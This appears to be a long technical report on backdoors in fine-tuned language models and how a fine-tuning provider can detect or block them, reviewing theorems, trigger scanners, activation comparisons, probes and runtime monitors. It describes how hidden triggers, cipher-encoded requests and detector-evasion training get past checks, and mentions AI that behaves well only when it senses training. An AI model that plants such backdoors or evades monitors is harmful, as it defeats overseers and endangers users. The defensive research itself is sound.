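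But the company has built in a backdoor that gets any application approved after a very slight change, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount, and it sells this service to applicants. Random applications almost never contain the right change, so the bank's accuracy check gives the same result with or without the backdoor, even though the check is secret, random and new to the company.

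In a fine-tuning service the roles are reversed. The company that trains the model also tests it, and the customer may be the hostile party.

### Black-box and white-box undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues define an undetectable backdoor by comparison with honest training. A tester receives a model that came from either an honest training procedure or a dishonest one, and outputs 1 to report a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester, the difference

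|P(output 1 for an honest model) − P(output 1 for a backdoored model)|

is negligible. Both "efficient" and "negligible" refer to a security parameter n, such as the length of a secret key. An efficient tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A negligible difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. An attacker can therefore put detection out of reach by making the key somewhat longer.

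The definition depends on what the tester can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can detect it by only putting questions to the model. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient tester can detect it even by reading all the weights. The bank saw less than either kind of tester, because it relied on a single accuracy figure.

The main theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Under that assumption, every training procedure has a dishonest counterpart that plants a black-box undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove the stronger result that a tester who can query both the original and the altered model cannot efficiently find even one input on which they differ. This remains true if the tester can read the altered model's weights, although the weights may then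 reveal that a backdoor exists. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them, so a provider shouldn't expect the assumption to fail.

The paper's white-box results are narrower. They cover two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, and the attacker has to control the random numbers used in training. Anyone who sees the trigger used once can also reuse it. With the black-box backdoor, someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one, so even if a provider blocked every triggered input it caught, the attacker could still make new ones.

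### Why secret prompts do not help

The theorem covers every efficient way of choosing questions, including writing secret prompts. Suppose a provider had a generator whose prompts contained the trigger once in a million times. The provider could run it a few million times, compare the two models' answers and find a difference, which the theorem rules out. The trigger probability p must therefore be negligible for every generator that anyone can run efficiently. The proof does not rely on the attacker knowing the prompts, so keeping them secret, drawing them at random or writing new ones for each job does not hinder the attacker.

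If the trigger is as hard to guess as a 128-bit cryptographic key, a provider that ran a trillion fresh prompts would have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of hitting it. Kerckhoffs's principle here favors the attacker, who can publish the whole method and keep only the key secret.

The tester in the theorem also has an advantage over a real provider, because it has the original model, which is identical except for the backdoor. Any difference between the two models' answers would therefore prove that a backdoor exists. A provider has the base model and the fine-tuned model, whose answers to many prompts differ because of the fine-tuning the customer paid for, so a difference does not prove a backdoor.

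Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how little a provider can learn when the trigger is rare but not cryptographically hidden. Suppose a share δ of real requests contains the trigger, and the trigger raises the average harm per request by L, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any estimate of real-world harm based on n random test prompts then has, in the worst case, an expected error of at least

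(δL / 4) × (1 − p)ⁿ.

The last factor is the chance that every prompt misses the trigger. If p is 1 in 10,000, and a customer uses the trigger in every request and always gets a harmful answer (so δ and L are both 1), the expected error is at least 24 percentage points with 330 prompts, 9 points with 10,000, and 1 point with 30,000.

Srivastava shows that choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help a tester find triggers if they are scattered at random and the model otherwise behaves exactly like a safe one. The chance of a hit in n questions is then at most n × p, whatever the strategy. Real backdoors often reveal more than this; Wang and Mannby's, for example, also reacted to unfamiliar cues.

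If the triggers are scattered at random, they should be as rare in real use as in testing. Only someone who knows where they are, as a hostile customer does, can use them often.

### A customer who supplies only data

In the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker produces the finished model. A customer of a hosted service never does, so the theorem doesn't show that such a customer can plant this kind of backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that further training leaves it unchanged. This would prevent a provider from removing a backdoor with extra training, but only if the customer could hand over a finished network.

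Goldwasser and colleagues considered poisoned training data only briefly. They thought it would probably be detectable with white-box access, because researchers already had statistical methods for finding the traces it leaves, but they did not prove this. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) still describes provably undetectable data poisoning as an open challenge.

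The result closest to a fine-tuning service is in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026), which studies the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. If the rule enters the model only through the labels, meaning which training prompts the attacker pairs with the bad answer, the attacker cannot teach the model a rule that nobody else could work out.

To prove this, suppose an attacker uses 5,000 labeled prompts to train a model that applies the rule correctly to 95% of new ones. A defender with 5,000 labeled prompts from the same source could run the same training and get a model that applies the rule just as accurately. If a rule is too hard to learn from labeled examples, the attacker's training will fail too.

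Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models applied the simpler rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies reached 85% to 93%. On the other rule, which came from a hard cryptographic problem, the attacked models and the defender's copies both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, even though the attacked models had memorized many of their training examples.

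This is encouraging for providers, but it leaves gaps. The defender needs examples already labeled as triggers or ordinary prompts. A provider has the customer's training file and can label its examples by their answers if the bad answers are openly harmful. It then has as many labeled examples as the attacker had. It can't do this if each answer looks harmless on its own.

Kaneko also tried collecting examples with an existing method that searches a model for triggers. For triggers that combined one or two pieces of text, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight pieces, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten pieces, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

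The theorem also assumes that the training prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts on which the backdoor has to work, and that the secret affects only the labels. A real customer writes both the prompts and the answers, and can violate either condition. The theorem doesn't cover Betley, Cocola and colleagues' inductive backdoors when the training data lacks the trigger. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness by choosing the training prompts, but nobody has proved that such an attack is impossible.

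Even where the theorem applies, it is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. An arbitrary trigger phrase is easy to reconstruct from labeled examples, but secret test prompts still fail to find it. Under Kaneko's assumptions, the customer cannot prevent a provider that has collected enough examples of the trigger from learning to recognize it.

### Later proofs about white-box testing

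Since 2022, researchers have extended the white-box results to larger networks, but in all of these results the attacker controls more than the training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a trainer can hide a backdoor even from a tester with unlimited computing power and all the weights, because honest and backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution. If the first layer compresses n inputs to m, the difference between the two distributions is roughly proportional to √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors.

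The networks must meet strict conditions. The first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which is very different from making a chatbot answer forbidden questions. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that one of the 2022 white-box backdoors gave its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key could manipulate the model at least as well.

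A 2024 extension covers some language models, but it is far too inefficient to use. Even its models without a hidden trigger have to contain deliberately scrambled programs, which ordinary models don't.

Nobody has a mathematical description of how the weights of honestly trained networks are distributed, so *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proves undetectability in an idealized setting but not for real trained networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the backdoored model with copies of one benign model that have random noise added to their weights.

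When a provider runs the training, it decides how to generate the random numbers and doesn't let customers edit the weights. Some services do let customers set the seed, but the risk is probably small, because a seed only selects one of the sequences that the provider's software can generate, and these proofs need an attacker who can shape the numbers directly. A provider could remove this risk by mixing in a secret number of its own, but honest customers then couldn't reproduce their training runs.

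### Adding noise to each input

If testing cannot find a backdoor, the provider may still be able to disable it during use. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a remedy that runs the model on several slightly altered copies of each input and averages the results. For example, the bank could vary the requested amount at random by up to $50. If the backdoor depends on the exact last digits, most copies will lack the trigger, so the average will be close to the normal decision.

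The remedy works against any model, however its maker built it, as long as the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But noise reduces accuracy, so the bank has to limit how much it adds. An application for $10,000 should get the same decision as one for $10,050, but not necessarily the same as one for $50,000. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the averaged model remains accurate only if the correct answer changes gradually as the input changes.

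The protection fails if the attacker knows the kind and size of the noise and designs the backdoor to survive it. Secrecy therefore has some value here, unlike in the choice of test prompts. A provider could keep the noise secret and vary it with each request. But secrecy doesn't help if the attacker designs the backdoor to survive the largest amount of noise that would leave the model useful.

This method is a poor fit for language models because a word can't be changed slightly, the way a dollar amount can be changed by $50. A provider could reword each request instead, but replacing one word can turn a harmless question into a harmful one. The correct answer then changes abruptly, so the accuracy proof does not apply.

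### A game about judging one input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, start from the same theorem. Since a defender may be unable to find a backdoor by examining the model alone, they also give the defender the input that might contain the trigger. The models in their game are functions from a known class F that output yes or no.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's detection method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from F.
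2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function it receives and run it on any number of random inputs. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so a useful method needs a confidence above 50%.

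How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure of this is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For example, the class of functions that return yes only for numbers above some cutoff has a VC dimension of 1. It can produce either answer for a single number, but given two numbers, it can't produce yes for the smaller and no for the larger.

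Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". A defender with unlimited computing power can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

The winning method estimates what the original function would have output. The defender runs the suspicious function on random inputs, learns a new function from the results, and checks whether the two functions give the same output on the input being tested. The backdoor affects few inputs, so a small enough sample will probably include none of them, and the new function will then behave like the original. Any single attempt can fail, so the defender repeats the process with new samples and takes a majority vote.

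With the constants in the proof, the guaranteed win rate is about 1 − 15 × VC × ε, given enough repetitions. The table compares this with the chance that at least one of 10,000 random tests uses an affected input.

| Share of inputs affected (ε) | 10,000 random tests include one | Guaranteed win rate in the game, VC = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 85% |
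| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 98.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.001% | over 99.99% |

A rare trigger is hard to find before deployment but easier to recognize when it is used. To hide the trigger from random tests, the attacker has to leave the model's outputs unchanged on almost all inputs. The defender can then use those unchanged outputs to predict what the original model would have produced.

The numbers are much less favorable for large neural networks. If the VC dimension were 10 billion, ε would have to be about 1 in 10 trillion for the guarantee to reach 98.5%. An arbitrary phrase could be that rare, but the defense would need an enormous amount of computation. Even in the third row of the table, the defender needs samples of about 200,000 answers, and the proof uses about 1,000 repetitions to bring one of its error terms below 1%. The exact learning method also takes exponential time.

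### Why the trigger has to be random

The guarantee depends on step 2. Christiano and colleagues show why with a class of indicator functions, each of which returns 1 for exactly one input and 0 for all others. The class has VC dimension 1 because no function in it returns 1 for two inputs. If the inputs are 20-bit strings, there are about a million possible inputs.

If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing the original function, it could choose an f that returns yes only for x* and an f* that returns yes only for some other random input. The two functions differ on just two inputs in a million, so the bound would imply a win rate above 99.99% for the defender. But whether the defender receives f or f*, it sees a function with a single randomly placed yes, together with a random input for which that function almost certainly returns no. The two cases look exactly the same, so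 no method can do better than chance.

This problem remains even though the provider of a fine-tuning service chooses the base model first, which prevents the customer from designing the original function around a trigger. Suppose the provider's function returns yes on only one input, chosen at random. A customer who can choose the trigger can pick that input and make the new function return yes on a different one instead. A defender who sees only the new function can again only guess. The learning method fails here because it predicts well on typical inputs, and the attacker has chosen an atypical one.

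Christiano and colleagues included the random draw because defense would otherwise be too hard to be worth studying. They were interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well only when it detects signs of training. No outside attacker picks the trigger in such a system, but they acknowledge that the random draw doesn't fit it well either.

### Which classes an efficient defender can protect

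A defender with limited computing power can still use the same method of learning and voting to protect any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Christiano and colleagues also constructed classes that are easy to defend but hard to learn, though these are rather artificial.

Small decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree sorts inputs using a series of yes/no questions, and each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely and the path to a leaf has 20 questions, only about one input in a million reaches that leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of random inputs can end up at leaves that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. A randomly drawn trigger is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the original, so it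 probably reaches one in the altered tree. The defender can therefore run the tree once and flag the input if its path was unusually long.

This method examines how the function reached its answer and requires no learning. Christiano and colleagues hope that similar "mechanistic" methods exist for other kinds of model, but they warn that checking each part of a model separately for unusual activity can miss a backdoor. In one of their examples, a logical formula has a backdoor that affects a single input, yet each part of the formula receives only common combinations of values, even on that input.

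Christiano and colleagues prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense does noticeably better than guessing for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, even when the trigger is random. These circuits are networks of simple logical operations that can compute anything an efficient program can. The proof assumes one-way functions and an efficient form of indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from.

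They consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce such a scrambled function. Kaneko argues that this obstacle can't arise if the backdoor enters only through labels, because training can then install only rules that are efficient to learn. This removes the obfuscation problem for some customers who supply only data, but it doesn't solve the problem that the customer chooses the trigger.

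### What a provider can take from the two results

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When the defender acts | Before deployment | When an input arrives |
| What the defender has | The model | The model and the input to judge |
| What the attacker controls | The finished model, or the randomness of training | The choice of function |
| Source of the trigger | The attacker | A random draw |
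| Result for efficient defenders | They cannot find the backdoor | They can protect some classes, but not general circuits |

The two results are compatible because the defender in the game has the one input that a tester before deployment cannot find. Together they give a theoretical reason to check real requests as they arrive. But the game's guarantee doesn't directly apply to a hostile customer, who chooses the trigger. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which studies a related game, also notes that a random trigger is easier to defend against than one the attacker chooses.

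A provider can make up for some of this with the base model, which the defender in the game doesn't have. The provider can send the customer's request to the base model and compare the two models' answers, so it doesn't need to learn a substitute for the original function. The customer's data never affected the base model, so a trigger taught in fine-tuning shouldn't work on it, however the customer chose the trigger. If the base model refuses and the fine-tuned model gives detailed instructions, the provider has a reason to block the answer.

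Some of these mismatches will come from accidental damage to honest customers' models, but the provider may want to block those answers too. The comparison is less useful when the base model would also have answered. For example, if the backdoor inserts security flaws into code, both models will write code, and someone still has to notice the flaw. The comparison also fails if the customer has taught the model a secret cipher, because the base model won't understand the request and the provider will learn nothing from its answer.

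The provider may also be able to correct a model's answers without determining whether it has a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues describe a method from *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) in which the defender queries a suspicious model and calculates from its replies an answer that is accurate on average. The efficient methods in that paper cover functions close to linear or polynomial, which are far simpler than a language model.

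The provider's other advantage is that it saw the model being trained. In the proof about circuits, the defender could easily recognize the trigger if it had the secret key used to build the backdoored function. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest studying games in which the defender knows more about how the attacker produced the function. Nobody has yet proved how much a fine-tuning provider's training records would help against a customer who can write any training data and choose the trigger.

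## Searching a model for its trigger

A provider can look for a backdoor even if none of its test prompts contain the trigger. It has the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and it can record the model's internal activity (the numbers the model calculates as it reads and writes). The proofs about white-box testing don't rule out success here, because they assume attackers who control more than the training data.

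### TrojAI's tests on unseen models

The longest trial of such methods was TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020, and a second phase from 2022 added more kinds of AI model and attempts to remove backdoors. Research teams built detectors, and evaluators scored them on models the teams had not seen, so the teams couldn't tune their detectors to the test models.

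*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the team had reference models for comparison, but was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that sets off the bad behavior. It needs far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

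Detectors transferred poorly to new kinds of model. Techniques that worked on image recognition often failed on language, and teams had to do significant work to adapt them. The evaluators also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops without anyone planting them, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these just like planted triggers. An honest customer's model can also contain one, so a provider that finds it might falsely accuse that customer.

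Reese and colleagues argue that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. They are right about the number of inputs. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five. Software can search for an image trigger by changing each pixel slightly and keeping the changes that help, but this doesn't work with words. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that attempts to search for the trigger and the bad output together tend to oscillate without settling on an answer.

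### Recovering a trigger from the model's memory

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft researchers (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describe a way to avoid most of this search. They found that backdoored models memorize their backdoor training examples especially well. Their scanner gets the model to reproduce its training data and looks for the trigger in the output.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. With no question to answer, the model often writes something close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
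2. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and joins fragments that keep recurring into longer strings.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three effects. A trigger tends to make the output less random and the model's usual answer unlikely. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the processing of later ones: the question takes little notice of the trigger. The scanner keeps the ten candidates that show these effects most strongly.
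4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers to different questions far more alike, or more than doubles the share of code with security flaws, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that responded to the trigger with a fixed sentence, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the false positive rate could still be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). In the models it missed, either the trigger didn't stand out in the recited text or the scanner ranked it too low. Model size made no obvious difference. The scanner caught all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, 10 of 12 versions of the larger Llama-3.1-8B, and 4 of 6 versions of a smaller Qwen model.

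The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the behavior about half the time, although Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that substitute words could set off backdoors. These inexact triggers make scanning easier but do little to help an ordinary screen.

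The scanner did worse in an independent test. *Localize-and-Detect* ran the released version on four models with a trigger phrase and detected two. It also tested 18 models that inserted biased content whenever they worked on a particular task, and detected none. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for eight clean models. The scanner wasn't intended for these models, which had no trigger phrase to recover, but a hostile customer can choose that kind of backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and recommends using it as one part of a larger defense.

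The scanner also depends on how much the model has memorized. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried the same approach on a backdoor of its own and found only weak signs of memorization. A fine-tuning provider has the customer's training file, so it can avoid this problem by taking recurring strings directly from the file. The scanner ranks candidates using three questions each and tests the best ten using 24 each, so checking 1,000 strings would take about 3,240 short runs of the model, plus a few to record its normal answers. Nobody appears to have tested this version. It would probably flag some honest customers, such as a retailer that trains its model to answer every message containing a return code with the same paragraph. Someone would have to read the paragraph to see that it is harmless.

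### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

Recovering a trigger phrase doesn't help if the backdoor responds to a subject or a situation. A provider can instead examine what the fine-tuning changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 pieces of random web text before and after fine-tuning. They recorded middle-layer activity for the first five tokens of each text and averaged the difference between the two versions of each model.

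The average difference was related to the fine-tuning, even though the web text was not. When the researchers converted the difference into the 20 tokens it most resembled, 20% to 80% of those tokens were relevant to the training subject. They also added an enlarged copy of the difference to the model's activity while it answered ordinary questions, which made it write text like its training data. For example, when a model trained to express a fondness for cats was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began writing about coffee for cat lovers.

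The researchers gave an AI agent these results for 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and asked it to work out what each model had learned.

| What the agent had | Broad purpose identified | Details also identified |
|---|---|---|
| Internal differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Internal differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No internal differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

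A provider already has the training data, so it usually knows the subject. The method is more useful when the data hides what the model is learning. The cat model had learned its preference only from sequences of numbers, and the agent identified it without asking any questions. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, which could read the training data but not the model's activity, had the most trouble with this kind of data. The cat result covers only one model and a harmless preference, but it suggests giving the same auditor access to both the training data and the model's activity.

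These traces show what a model learned but not whether a hidden condition controls it. An honest customer's training on one narrow subject also leaves strong traces, so the provider should look for a mismatch between the traces and the apparent purpose of the data. Broad training on general conversation left few or no traces.

Comparing models' outputs sometimes works better than comparing their internal activity. *Localize-and-Detect* ranked 141 tasks by how much each model had changed on them. Comparing next-token probabilities put the poisoned task in the top three for 73 of 108 poisoned models, while two measures of internal activity did so for only 25 and 29. The internal measures succeeded for all 108 when the researchers could also compare each model with clean fine-tuned models. Few outside auditors have a collection of such models, but a provider that has served thousands of honest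 customers does. Even then, the better internal measure couldn't distinguish poisoning from ordinary training on the three tasks where the researchers checked, because it also ranked each task first in a clean model trained on that task.

The base model is a poor reference if honest fine-tuning has changed the model a lot. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* instead uses a clean model trained to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal effects of fine-tuning but not the backdoor, because none of those prompts trigger it. The remaining difference between the copy and the suspect model should then be small on most prompts and large on triggered ones.

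In eight backdoored models, triggered prompts produced a gap 7 to 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses, which resembled the trigger without matching it, produced gaps about 0.5 to 33 standard deviations above that average. So a provider can sometimes tell from the gap that it is getting close to a trigger, even though it couldn't tell from the model's answers. But with the least revealing backdoors, a near miss produced almost the same gap as an ordinary prompt.

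The researchers measured this with 518 groups of prompts, including a few they had deliberately added that were close to the triggers. The results therefore show that the method can recognize such prompts, but not that a provider's own collection would include any. The method also requires a short training run for every model the provider checks, which could cost more than a small customer's job.

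### Probes that check each request

A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. It multiplies each of a layer's thousands of output numbers by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Developers set the weights by training the probe on labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests.

Probes have done very well on research models with planted backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that recognized when such a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99 (guessing gives 0.5), even though their training examples didn't contain the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal signals separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. But these signals did not always control the behavior, so suppressing them might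 not disable the backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that methods of this kind need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a tester normally doesn't have. These results therefore don't mean that a probe can find a trigger before deployment. During real use, though, the customer supplies the prompts.

### A benchmark with held-out attacks

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) tested probes under the conditions closest to those a provider faces. In its benchmark, a hostile customer controls the training data and settings and teaches the model to understand encoded requests, so that neither the data nor the later requests look harmful. The study fine-tuned separate copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, some for seven such attacks and others for honest purposes such as general conversation and protein science.

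They trained the probe on honest models and four of the encodings. They held out three others, two related to the training encodings and one from a different family. For comparison, they had a Claude model read each request, asked the fine-tuned model to judge its own requests, and ran OpenAI's public moderation tool. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in each group.

| Monitor | Honest models | Encodings used to train the probe | Held-out encodings |
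|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 99.6–100% | 100% | 96.8–99.5% |
| Claude | 83.0–99.7% | 45.8–100% | 80.7–100% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 86.0–99.9% | 87.4–99.9% | 88.5–99.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 65.9–99.8% | 0% | 0–0.2% |

The probe's main advantage was consistency. Claude and the fine-tuned model both did better on the held-out encoding where the probe did worst, but each missed many requests in other encodings. A monitor's worst result matters most, because a hostile customer would choose the encoding that the monitor handles worst. A version of the probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar encodings, but adding a single family of encodings to its training improved it dramatically.

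The benchmark probably overstates the accuracy of every monitor that can recognize an encoding, because the attacked models received only harmful encoded requests. A monitor that flagged anything encoded would have made no mistakes on them. A real provider may have honest customers who send compressed records, unusual notation or a private shorthand, and the results don't show whether the probe would wrongly flag their requests.

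The probe also detects harmful requests, but some backdoors work without them. For example, a model could add security flaws to ordinary code when a harmless request contains the trigger. To catch this, the provider would need a different probe, trained to detect when the model is about to misbehave, or a check on the finished code.

### What a runtime monitor costs

A runtime monitor gives the provider another chance to catch a trigger that the screen missed, and it can check every request instead of a sample. If 5 of a customer's 100,000 requests are harmful, spot checks of a random 1% will probably miss all of them. A monitor that caught only half of all harmful requests would flag at least one of the five 97% of the time if its misses were independent. They may not be, because a monitor that misses a trigger once will probably miss it again.

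False alarms determine how much work this creates. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of ordinary requests, which matches the probe's highest error rate on any honest model in the benchmark, it will raise about 400 false alarms in those 100,000 requests. Reading the flagged requests takes less work than reading a random 1% and is far more likely to turn up a harmful one, but 400 false alarms is still a lot for one customer.

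Delay depends on the kind of monitor. A probe uses numbers the model already calculates. In a model with 70 billion parameters, processing one token takes roughly 70 billion multiplications, and a probe on one layer adds about 8,000. The probe can finish before the model starts its answer, so the user shouldn't notice it. Having the base model answer the same request roughly doubles the computation. If the provider waits to compare complete answers that take ten seconds to write, the user sees nothing for ten seconds. A provider can avoid most of this extra computation and delay by running the probe on every request and the comparison only on requests the probe flags.

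Privacy also depends on what happens after a request is flagged. The provider can keep the number the probe produces without storing the request. Reading flagged requests is more intrusive. If patients' questions set off 400 false alarms, a hospital might reasonably object to a stranger reading them. A provider that used another company's model as a monitor would expose every request to that company.

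The provider could instead answer flagged requests with the base model, which never learned the backdoor. An honest customer would occasionally get a less specialized answer, and nobody would have to read the request. A person would step in only if one account kept setting off the monitor. But customers whose software relies on a format that only the fine-tuned model produces might prefer an error message to an unusable answer.

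### Attackers who train against the detector

Once a detector is published, attackers could train a model to keep its backdoor while looking normal on whatever the detector measures. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), an attack that shaped a model's attention during training left overall attention statistics that looked like those of clean models. Microsoft's scanner uses attention differently, so this result doesn't show that the same attack would defeat it.

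That attacker changed the training objective, the formula that defines what counts as an improvement during training. Customers of a hosted service can't change it, so they can't instruct the provider's software to keep the model's internal activity close to normal. They also never see that activity, so they can't measure how well an attempt worked.

Some evidence suggests that detection can work even against a stronger attacker. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested an attacker who controlled all of the training, including the data and the objective, and who trained the backdoored model to match a clean model's activations. The attack could not hide the difference between the two models' activations without weakening the backdoor. Hiding it should be harder for a customer who controls only the data. But the paper tested only one natural form of the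 attack, and the attacker did not know the defender's prompts or random seed. A provider relying on this result should keep both secret.

Other detectors are vulnerable to changes in the training data alone. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in enough unrelated text removed most of the traces their method relied on, though in some models it also weakened what the training was meant to teach. *Localize-and-Detect* tested 12 attacks that varied their wording to avoid its search for repeated phrases. The variation made all 12 less effective, and the method caught the two that still worked well, but it had missed an earlier attack of the same general kind. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that additional training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, so the scanner could no longer benefit from partial matches.

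So a customer's lack of control over the model's internals makes evasion harder, but how much harder depends on the detector. It should matter most with probes, since evading one means changing how the model represents a harmful request while preserving its ability to answer. This is reasonable to expect, but Youstra and colleagues did not test their probes against customers trying to evade them. They also did not train the probes against a newer type of attack, which hides information in harmless variations in a model's answers.

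One of their experiments suggests a use for secrecy and randomization. After training a probe, they removed the pattern it relied on from the recorded activity and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this hundreds of times, and each of the first 100 probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. A provider could train many such probes, keep them secret and choose a few at random for each model. A customer who evaded one would not necessarily evade the others, although training that disturbs one pattern might disturb many of them.

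A monitor that visibly blocks requests in daily use also reveals more than a screen does. A screen gives the customer one verdict per fine-tuning job, but the monitor gives one on every message, so the customer can try a thousand variations for very little money. Secrecy won't protect the probes for long under those conditions. The provider should count each account's flags and suspend the account after a few, pending review, so that a customer searching for a gap risks losing access to the model before finding one.
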